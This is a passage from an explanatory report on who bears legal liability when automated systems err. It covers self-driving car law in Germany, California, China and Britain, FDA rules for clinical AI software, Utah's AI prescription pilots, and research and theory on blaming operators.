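In Germany, the person who switches the system on remains the driver in law, so they have no equivalent of the British immunity. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to the victim regardless of fault. If an automated system was driving, the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million, twice the ordinary limit. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The keeper's compulsory insurance covers both, and a victim can claim directly from the insurer.

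A 2021 law also allowed level 4 vehicles with no driver on board, but only in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who may be elsewhere and can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre.

### California

Police in California used to have no one to ticket when an empty car broke a traffic rule. Since 1 July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

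The notice is weaker than a traffic ticket. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that it carries no set penalty. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the manufacturer to report its own violation.

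Other parts of the new rules did strengthen the DMV's powers. It could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit, but can now also cut the size of a fleet or restrict where and when it operates. Negligence and product liability law still determine who compensates a victim, and a state statute still defines the person in the driver's seat as the vehicle's operator.

### China

China has relied on regional rules and special permissions more than on a national law. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation makes the driver responsible for violations and accidents, or the owner or manager if the car has no driver. Whoever pays compensation can recover it from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

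Under China's national pilot scheme for level 3 and 4 cars, which four ministries set up in November 2023, insurance pays first and the company using the car covers the rest of its side's share. That company can then claim from the manufacturer, the software developer or the safety operator if they were at fault. When the industry ministry approved the first two level 3 models in December 2025, it confined them to company fleets on set roads in Beijing and Chongqing. The rules therefore did not yet settle the liability of a private owner who watches a film while the car drives itself.

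### What Mercedes accepted for Drive Pilot

In 2022 Mercedes-Benz announced that it would take legal responsibility for crashes that happened while Drive Pilot, its level 3 system, was driving. *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars* reports that this covered accidents caused by faults in the technology, but not those caused by a driver's breach of the duty of care. The car gave a ten-second warning before it handed back control. Mercedes's responsibility ended when the driver took over, and it did not cover crashes caused by the driver failing to take over in time.

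Much of what Mercedes announced was already the law. Under German law as Mercedes describes it, a manufacturer may have to pay for damage caused by a product defect in any car, automated or conventional. The announcement may have made the company less likely to blame its customers in court, but it was not a promise to pay for every crash.

Mercedes no longer offers Drive Pilot on new cars. It began selling the system in Germany in May 2022, first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h, and then in California and Nevada for speeds up to 40 mph. Only the S-Class and EQS offered Drive Pilot, and Mercedes left it out of the revised versions because of weak demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, from auto motor und sport, adds that the old computers could not handle higher speeds.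 Neither explanation involves liability. Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h but has not given a firm date.

Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, does more of the driving, including changing lanes and handling junctions in cities. But it is a level 2 system, so the driver has more of the responsibility.

### A crash nine seconds after the request

Suppose a level 3 car is driving on a motorway at 60 km/h when it prompts the person to take over. The person is watching a film and does nothing. Nine seconds later, still in automated mode, the car hits a stopped vehicle and injures someone inside.

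The car covers 150 metres in that time. With moderate braking of 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 35 metres to stop, so it had plenty of room if its sensors could detect the vehicle.

| Law | Who answers for the driving | Who pays the victim first |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, once the Act is in force | The self-driving entity, if the transition period is longer than nine seconds | The car's insurer |
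| Germany | The person, for not taking over without delay | The car's insurer, for the keeper and the driver |
| California | The manufacturer can receive a notice; the person may also be at fault | Whichever party the victim claims from, or its insurer |
| Shenzhen | The person, as the driver | The car's insurer, then the driver for any remainder |

In Britain, a shorter period would probably not change the result. If it were eight seconds, the immunity would have ended a second before the crash. But the car would then have had to deal safely with a person who did not respond, and driving into a stopped vehicle is hard to call safe. Even if the person lost the immunity, the prosecution would still have to prove an offence. The person is at greater legal risk if the car does what its authorisation requires, such as stopping in its lane, and they then fail to do something a careful driver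 would have done.

German law is harder on the person. Drivers in simulator studies take over in under three seconds on average, so a court would probably find that nine seconds of inaction was too long. The crash would also be strong evidence of a defect, which the insurer could use to recover money from the manufacturer. Under the United Nations regulation used to approve Drive Pilot, the car has to keep driving during a takeover request and brake for an imminent collision. If the person does not respond, it normally starts to stop itself no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

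The Californian notice could apply here because the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* counts level 3 cars as autonomous vehicles. In a civil case, a jury could divide fault between the person and the manufacturer, as one did after the Key Largo crash. The evidence should be better, since the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a recorder that keeps sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision, long enough to include the request.

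Under Mercedes's 2022 terms, the crash would fall within the ten-second warning, so the company would apparently accept liability if a fault in the system caused it. If the crash had happened two seconds later, Mercedes could have argued that the driver had failed to take over. The victim, who had not agreed to these terms, could still sue over a defect.

### Remote operators of driverless taxis

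A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, but people in a control room still help it. California distinguishes remote drivers, who steer or brake the car in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car information or a new goal and leave the driving to the software. If an assistant tells a car that a closed lane is open and the car drives into roadworks, both the advice and the software that acted on it contributed to the crash.

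Britain will license companies, called "no-user-in-charge operators", to detect and respond to problems during a journey. Their tasks include maintaining the vehicle and handling breakdowns, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. A car cannot rely on the operator's staff to avoid crashes, because a car that needs someone to watch it and step in immediately fails the self-driving test. The government may not penalise the self-driving entity for a traffic violation caused wholly by the operator's breach of its licensing rules. Running a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

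Remote support had its first large test on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and on one call they waited on hold for 53 minutes. A control room staffed for occasional problems could not cope when one cause stopped many cars at once. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

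The state also requires training and a driving licence for both jobs. The Assembly paper points out gaps in the rules. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, and taxi drivers' hours are also limited, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so staff can work from abroad.

These rules cover whether workers are fit for the job, but ordinary negligence law still decides who pays for their mistakes. If the company uses a contractor abroad instead of an employee, the victim may find the contractor hard to sue, and would probably have to argue that the company chose, trained or supervised the contractor badly, or that the taxi was defective. German law partly addresses this by requiring the vehicle's keeper to insure the technical supervisor's liability too.

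## Medical software and the clinician's liability

Lawmakers have begun to define when the person in an automated car stops being responsible for the driving. American medicine has no equivalent rule. Software that advises on patient care can reach the market by two main routes, as exempt decision support or as a medical device. In both cases, a clinician usually makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

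### Advice that a doctor can check

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Exempt software is not a medical device in law, so its developer can sell it without a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency published its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, replacing a version only 23 days old. To be exempt, software has to meet all of these conditions:

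- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or a sensor.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that lists suitable cholesterol drugs from a patient's record can be exempt from FDA regulation. A program that measures a nodule on a CT scan cannot be, even if a radiologist checks every measurement. Urgency also matters, because a doctor in a hurry may not have time to review the program's output. The FDA will not regulate a program that estimates long-term heart risk from weight, smoking and blood pressure, but will regulate the same program if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

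Software that gives one answer instead of several options does not strictly qualify for exemption from the FDA's device rules, because it directs the doctor. But the agency says it will not enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under these conditions, a program that recommends a particular antibiotic for the doctor to consider can go unregulated.

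The FDA recommends that developers describe the method, data and validation results in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient inputs, so that doctors can independently review its recommendations. The agency gives automation bias as a reason for requiring that doctors be able to do this. But the legal test is whether the developer intends the software to allow independent review, so developers do not have to measure how often doctors catch a wrong recommendation.

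A doctor can compare a guideline-based suggestion with the guideline, but a description of a network's training data does not explain why the network made a particular recommendation for a particular patient. This is a serious gap for learned components. Physicians in Pakistan scored 14 points lower when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice, even though they were free to reject it. If a doctor relies on exempt software and harms someone, the developer can reply that it told doctors to use their own judgment.

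### Clearance with a clinician in charge

Most medical software that the FDA reviews goes through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology.

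The FDA usually clears these products to assist a clinician. For example, software may mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, while the radiologist reads the whole image and signs the report. As with PAPNET, the developer then has to show only that readers do well with the software's help.

The clearance also affects who is blamed. A radiologist who signs a report without looking at the image has used the software for a purpose it was not cleared for. In most states, the maker of a prescription device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The patient may still have a product liability claim over the design, but a malpractice claim against the radiologist is more familiar to lawyers and usually needs no evidence about how a neural network works.

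Newer products do more of the work without changing this arrangement. In 2026 the FDA granted breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not clearance, to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, both draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. If a draft omits a finding, the radiologist has no mark on the image to check.

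In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a framework that would rank these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency is also considering tests modelled on the way human clinicians earn their credentials. It has not yet proposed any new requirements.

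### An eye test that reports its own result

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician reading the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. Staff in a family doctor's office photograph both eyes. The software refers the patient to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, and recommends another test in 12 months if it does not. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

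*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, recruited at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography ran the test after four hours of training. To establish the correct diagnoses, specialist photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 people whose eyes the centre could grade.

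| | Result | 95% interval | Goal set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: people with the disease whom the test referred | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity: people without it whom the test cleared | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |

The percentages are adjusted because the trial recruited extra high-risk patients. The interval for sensitivity extends below the goal of 85 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be a little lower than that.

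Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people and 100 of them have more than mild disease. The test will refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It will also refer about 84 people who don't have it, so nearly half of the referrals will be unnecessary.

Those error rates would be unacceptable in an aircraft, but they explain why 819 people were enough to test the software acting alone. The regulator accepted a test that misses about one case in eight, and demonstrating that level of accuracy takes hundreds of patients rather than billions of hours of operation. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next year's test can catch many of the missed cases, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination at all. The reading centre also provided reliable answers to check the software against, which nobody has for most of the images a car's camera takes.

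The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the test's results and carries malpractice insurance. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), its founder, Abràmoff, and his coauthors Tobey and Char argue that a developer should be liable for harm from an autonomous diagnosis when the user has followed the instructions, because it is wrong to hold family doctors liable for a diagnosis they are not comfortable making themselves. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a similar policy in 2019.

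This does not protect a doctor who ignores a referral or tests someone outside the approved group. It also does not mean that every missed case leads to compensation. The developer has published the sensitivity, so a patient would probably have to show something worse than an ordinary miss, such as a fault in the software.

### Approving updates in advance

Developers want to improve a network as new images arrive, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes each intended change, sets out how the developer will make and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks.

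Suppose the maker of an eye test wants to support a second model of camera. Its plan might require testing on images from 800 new patients, none of them used in training, and sensitivity of at least 85 per cent on both cameras. If the retrained network met these requirements, the maker could release it without another review. The plan could not add a test for glaucoma, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

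Congress also limited how far standards can slip through a series of updates. A competitor seeking clearance by comparison must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under a plan.

Updating medical software under a change control plan authorized by the FDA is much quicker than recertifying aviation software after each retraining. However, the FDA judges the test procedure before the network that must pass it has been trained. Clinicians may also have to adjust, since a radiologist who has learned where one version tends to fail could be supervising a different one the next month. The FDA recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users about the plan and the changes made under it.

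### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions under an agreement with the state. The software checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025.

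In October 2026 the state announced a bolder pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health scores a patient's acne from photographs and writes first-time prescriptions for creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the stages of review, which are similar to Doctronic's:

| A doctor reviews | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
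| Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A sample, each month | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Doctronic's founders have described a stricter first stage with 250 renewals in each drug category, according to Fortune (2026). By the rule of three, 250 patients without a dangerous error would show only that such errors affect fewer than about 1.2 per cent of patients.

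The early results give little reason to skip the first stage. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. Out of 100 requests, the software would therefore have renewed six or seven that a doctor would not have renewed as they stood. Nolla must reach 95 per cent agreement before it can move to the next stage, and cannot miss any patient who should not have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of that threshold if the two companies count agreement in the same way.

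About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". But a doctor still had to authorise every renewal, so those months did not test the software acting alone.

Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its software. IT Brief UK reports the company's claim that this gives the software the same legal responsibility as a prescribing doctor, and quotes Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying "we will take the risk". The company's agreement with Utah requires it to have adequate financial resources and to cover any claims against the state offices that signed the agreement, but does not list insurance among its obligations. Patients therefore depend on the limits and exclusions of a policy that the company chose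 to buy.

The pilots do not protect anyone from being sued. Utah has agreed not to take licensing action against clinicians who only lend their names to prescriptions that the software wrote, but a harmed patient keeps every legal remedy and could still sue a doctor over a prescription the doctor never saw. Holland & Knight note that the newer agreements leave the professional standard of care unchanged.

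Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company would bear a prescribing doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

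Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The state refused, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every refill, but later removed two drugs from the list. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews in Nolla's pilot.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients is a medical device, even if a doctor could have reviewed them thoroughly. A federal project is instead seeking the FDA's authorisation. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, has awarded the company UpDoc up to $9.2 million to build a heart-failure agent that can act autonomously once authorised.

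### When the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects right advice

Most doctors who use AI still make the final decision, so their liability depends on malpractice law, which is negligence law applied to professionals. Expert witnesses usually establish the standard of care by describing what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor who receives a treatment recommendation from software:

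| Software recommends | Right for this patient? | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | Yes | No injury | Injury, and the doctor is liable |
| Standard treatment | No | Injury, but no liability | No injury |
| Unusual treatment | Yes | No injury | Injury, but no liability |
| Unusual treatment | No | Injury, and the doctor is liable | No injury |

Doctors can be liable only if they depart from standard treatment, whatever the software recommended. A doctor who departs from it cannot use the software's advice as a defence, and a doctor who ignores correct but unusual advice is not liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use software to confirm what they would have done anyway, so patients lose the benefit of the software when its advice is better than standard treatment.

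In diagnosis, a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning cannot defend the decision by pointing to a standard treatment, because the question is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. The software's mark on the image is evidence that the tumour was visible.

The standard of care can also change. If most competent radiologists come to use a tool, working without it may become negligent. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, approved malpractice principles that give juries more room to find customary practice inadequate. A hospital can be liable too if it chooses or maintains the software carelessly.

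### What mock jurors decide

Experiments suggest that jurors do not follow the legal analysis exactly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a patient was harmed. In each story, software recommended either the standard drug dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

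Participants judged doctors more favourably for giving standard care and for following the software. Doctors were protected when they accepted a recommendation for the standard dose, but those who rejected a recommendation for an unusual dose and gave standard care did not gain similar protection. According to the legal analysis, rejecting unusual advice should be the safe choice, so on this evidence jurors may discourage the use of AI less than the law does.

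Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found a cost to disagreeing with software in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who thought that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
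| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI detected it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overruling a correct AI made the radiologist look worse to participants by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the radiologist looked better by only 6 and 2 points, which could be chance. Telling some participants how often the AI was wrong, for example that half of its warnings were false alarms, tended to help the radiologist.

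Real jurors hear experts and deliberate together, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. But radiologists who expect to be treated this way have a reason to go along with warnings they believe are false. That would lead to more unnecessary scans and biopsies and weaken the independent judgment that the software's clearance depends on. A hospital that records each disagreement also creates evidence for a future claimant.

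### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. The bill would make AI developers immune from civil claims over errors their AI makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer qualifies for the immunity only if it publishes a model card, which summarises how the model was built and how it performs, and a specification of the model's intended behaviour. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered type of failure. The immunity does not cover recklessness or fraud.

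Lummis argues that professionals already have a duty to verify what they rely on, and that publishing specifications would let them choose tools intelligently. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) denies that the bill creates blanket immunity. Publishing specifications would help, because a hospital buying a language model today may not get them. A doctor also knows things about the patient that the developer cannot know.

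But the documents describe a model's general performance, and a doctor needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong. If a model card reports errors in 2 per cent of cases, the doctor still has to find them, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many doctors would not. The developer could correct an error for every patient at once, but the bill would reduce its financial reason to do so, because it would pay nothing in these cases for carelessness that falls short of recklessness.

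The bill could also leave some patients with no one to claim compensation from. Suppose a model overlooks a rare drug interaction that a competent doctor would not have known about either. A doctor who follows the model's advice has met the standard of care and is not liable. The patient could otherwise try to show that the model was defective, but the bill would make the developer immune as well, provided its documents were in order.

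The shield would suit a tool whose answers a doctor can check quickly, such as one that cites the guideline it used, but it fits poorly where checking takes as much work as making the diagnosis. It would probably not cover IDx-DR or the later stages of the Utah pilots, because in those cases no professional reviews the answer before the patient receives it.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it there in June 2026. Congress has until early January to pass it.

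## Arguments over whether the operator should answer

Lawmakers who decide whether a doctor or a driver should answer for a machine's error, as the RISE Act's sponsors do, have to allocate both blame and liability. Blame is the criticism or punishment a person deserves, while liability is a duty to pay. A company can owe compensation for an accident that nobody deserves blame for. Some of the best-known arguments about operators treat the two together, which makes the problem look harder than it is.

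### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is fairly responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. People are fairly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives, which gives them control.
2. Operators get this control from the manual, which tells them how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves differently, responsibility passes to the manufacturer, whose programmers could have found and corrected the fault.
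3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither operator nor manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody then has enough control to be fairly responsible. Society has to give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation. Matthias doubts that expert supervisors can fill the gap, because many of these machines are meant for places without an expert or for tasks too fast for one to follow.

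The claim that nobody can predict what the machine will do is weakest for the products that regulators approve, because their networks mostly do not change after release and developers can measure how often they are wrong. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. But we often blame people for running a known risk, even if they could not know whom it would hurt. A freight company that knows its trucks fail to detect 15 per cent of people in dark clothes at night can foresee that a truck will probably hit someone.

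Matthias's medical example also weakens his argument. The designers of software that looks for lung cancer made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias excuses the programmer, who did the best anyone could. This excuse rests on the programmer's care rather than a lack of control, because the programmer chose which kind of error the software would tend to make. Matthias also accepts that nobody is responsible when a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, a case that involves no learning. At least part of the responsibility gap is therefore the familiar accident without fault, for which society already spreads the cost through insurance and taxes.

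One reply to Matthias is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for an eye test that works without a clinician, the kind of situation he thought people could not supervise. Britain will name a company to answer for each self-driving car, and the EU's new directive makes manufacturers pay for defects without proof of fault. These arrangements close the gap in compensation. There is still no one to blame when everyone took proper care, but that seems tolerable, since punishing a careful person would do the victim little good.

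Another reply is that responsibility can be shared. The Key Largo jury divided fault by percentages, and nobody had to show that the driver or Tesla had complete control. Sharing works less well outside a courtroom, where each contributor can blame the others.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that blame in such cases tends to fall on the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, even when the operator had little control. She writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability.

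Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging filter that set off the accident, but early headlines still blamed human error. The case fits her concept well because the operators acted reasonably on wrong information from a system other people had designed.

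Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, fits less well. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The pilots had more than four minutes to apply the standard remedy, which was to lower the nose. They made a serious mistake, but the designers had made it more likely. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so each correct attempt to lower the nose set it off again. Airbus had also begun to replace that type of sensor because of icing, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

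Elish herself offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. In the 1980s this radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that crumple zones form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator could see that something was wrong. The Therac-25 accidents became public slowly, and the technicians had almost no sign of a fault.

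In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, as her theory would predict. But the operator had enough control to prevent the crash by paying attention. If the outcome was unfair, it was because the company was treated so leniently. Her theory fits the Key Largo case poorly, because the jury blamed both the driver and Tesla.

### Whom people blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this tendency in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. In the key version, either the human or the machine drove while the other monitored, and both failed to swerve. Participants rated each one's blame and causal responsibility out of 100.

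| Study | Participants | Story | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

People blamed the machine less when a human was present. In the first study, a machine driver received a blame score of 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did. If only one party made a mistake, people blamed that party far more, whether it was human or machine.

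The last two studies used the same kind of story, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 points suggests that the bias in the general population is real but small, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 4 points. Awad and colleagues nevertheless expected juries to go too easy on carmakers. The Key Largo jury, which heard detailed evidence about the car, did not do so, though that is only one case.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues told 250 people about a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over and then crashed. Participants blamed the driver about 56 points more than the manufacturer. It made no detectable difference whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had begun to daydream. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash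 but did not blame the driver less, which makes these results the best support for Elish.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. Participants held passengers in driverless cars more responsible for a pedestrian's injury than passengers in ordinary taxis, although neither group could control the vehicle.

Other results point the opposite way. In an earlier study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, people blamed a semi-automated car and its manufacturer more than the driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) studied humans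 and machines that acted independently in driving, medicine and war. Its 628 participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine.

The supervisor's role may explain some of the difference. People seem to blame a human more when the story makes that human responsible for catching the machine's mistakes, although Liu's study does not fit this explanation. If the explanation is right, a developer can move blame onto users partly by calling them supervisors.

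### The case for holding the operator liable

Supporters of operator liability argue that it gives operators a reason to stay attentive, that the operator often has the last chance to prevent harm, and that society pays professionals to exercise judgment. American aviation rules reflect this view by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, with final authority over it, even when the autopilot is flying.

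The argument that liability encourages attention applies better to deliberate choices than to lapses. The prospect of a lawsuit might persuade a driver to put a phone away, but it can do much less to prevent the loss of vigilance seen in supervision experiments, even among motivated people. A fair rule would therefore distinguish a supervisor who streams a television show from one whose mind wanders after hours in which nothing happens, though the participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues did not make this distinction.

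Having the last chance to act is also not always enough to justify blame, because the person who acts last may have the least information and the least time. It justifies blaming a driver who had several clear seconds to respond and ignored them, but not one whose only alert came too late to act on, unless that driver should already have seen the danger.

The argument from professional judgment is strongest, because professionals have training, authority to refuse the machine's advice and, usually, insurance. It applies only if they exercise that judgment, and jurors seem to care whether they do. In a 2026 follow-up to the mock-juror study of radiologists, nearly 300 people considered a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent found fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after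 seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it both before and after. But a second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, regardless of who is to blame.

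Suppose the network in the freight yard makes an error that would injure someone once in ten years, and the injury costs $1 million. Without precautions, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The contractor could supervise properly by watching fewer trucks on shorter shifts, which would cost $20,000 a year in lost pay. Alternatively, the developer could add a radar that prevents 80 per cent of the injuries and costs $50,000 a year. If the contractor catches a share $q$ of the errors, the yearly totals are

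$$\text{supervision: } 20{,}000 + 100{,}000\,(1-q) \qquad \text{radar: } 50{,}000 + 20{,}000 = 70{,}000$$

| Errors the contractor catches | Total cost with supervision | Total cost with radar | Cheaper avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $30,000 | $70,000 | Contractor |
| 59% | $61,000 | $70,000 | Contractor |
| 30% | $90,000 | $70,000 | Developer |
| 10% | $110,000 | $70,000 | Developer |

The answer changes when the catch rate falls below 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, supervision costs more than the harm it prevents. Because people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, improving the network can turn the developer into the cheaper avoider. (Fewer errors also make every precaution less worthwhile, and if they became rare enough, neither would pay for itself.)

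Developers can also spread the cost of a fix over all their customers. If retraining on more night images costs $5,000 per yard and halves the errors, the total cost is $55,000, which is lower than the total with any supervisor who catches less than 65 per cent of errors.

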